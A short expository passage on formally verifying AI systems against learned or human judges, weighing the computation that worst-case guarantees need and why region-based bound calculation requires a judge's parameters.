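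Supporters of learned judges reply that a judge somewhat slower than the system should increase the computation needed for verification only somewhat. The disagreement is about how many judgements verification requires. If a worst-case guarantee needs thousands of times as many judgements as training did, and the ratio grows as the environment becomes more complex, verification may take too much computation even with a fast judge. But a rule that almost any network satisfies, or that a small change to the network would make it satisfy, may take little computation to verify even if the task itself was hard to learn.

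A verifier can calculate bounds for whole regions of inputs instead of checking inputs one at a time. If the judge is a learned model, the verifier needs its parameters and has to analyse them together with the system's, so using a larger judge to get better judgments makes the calculation harder. The verifier can't do this with a human judge, because people can answer questions about particular pictures but can't supply a formula for calculating the bounds.
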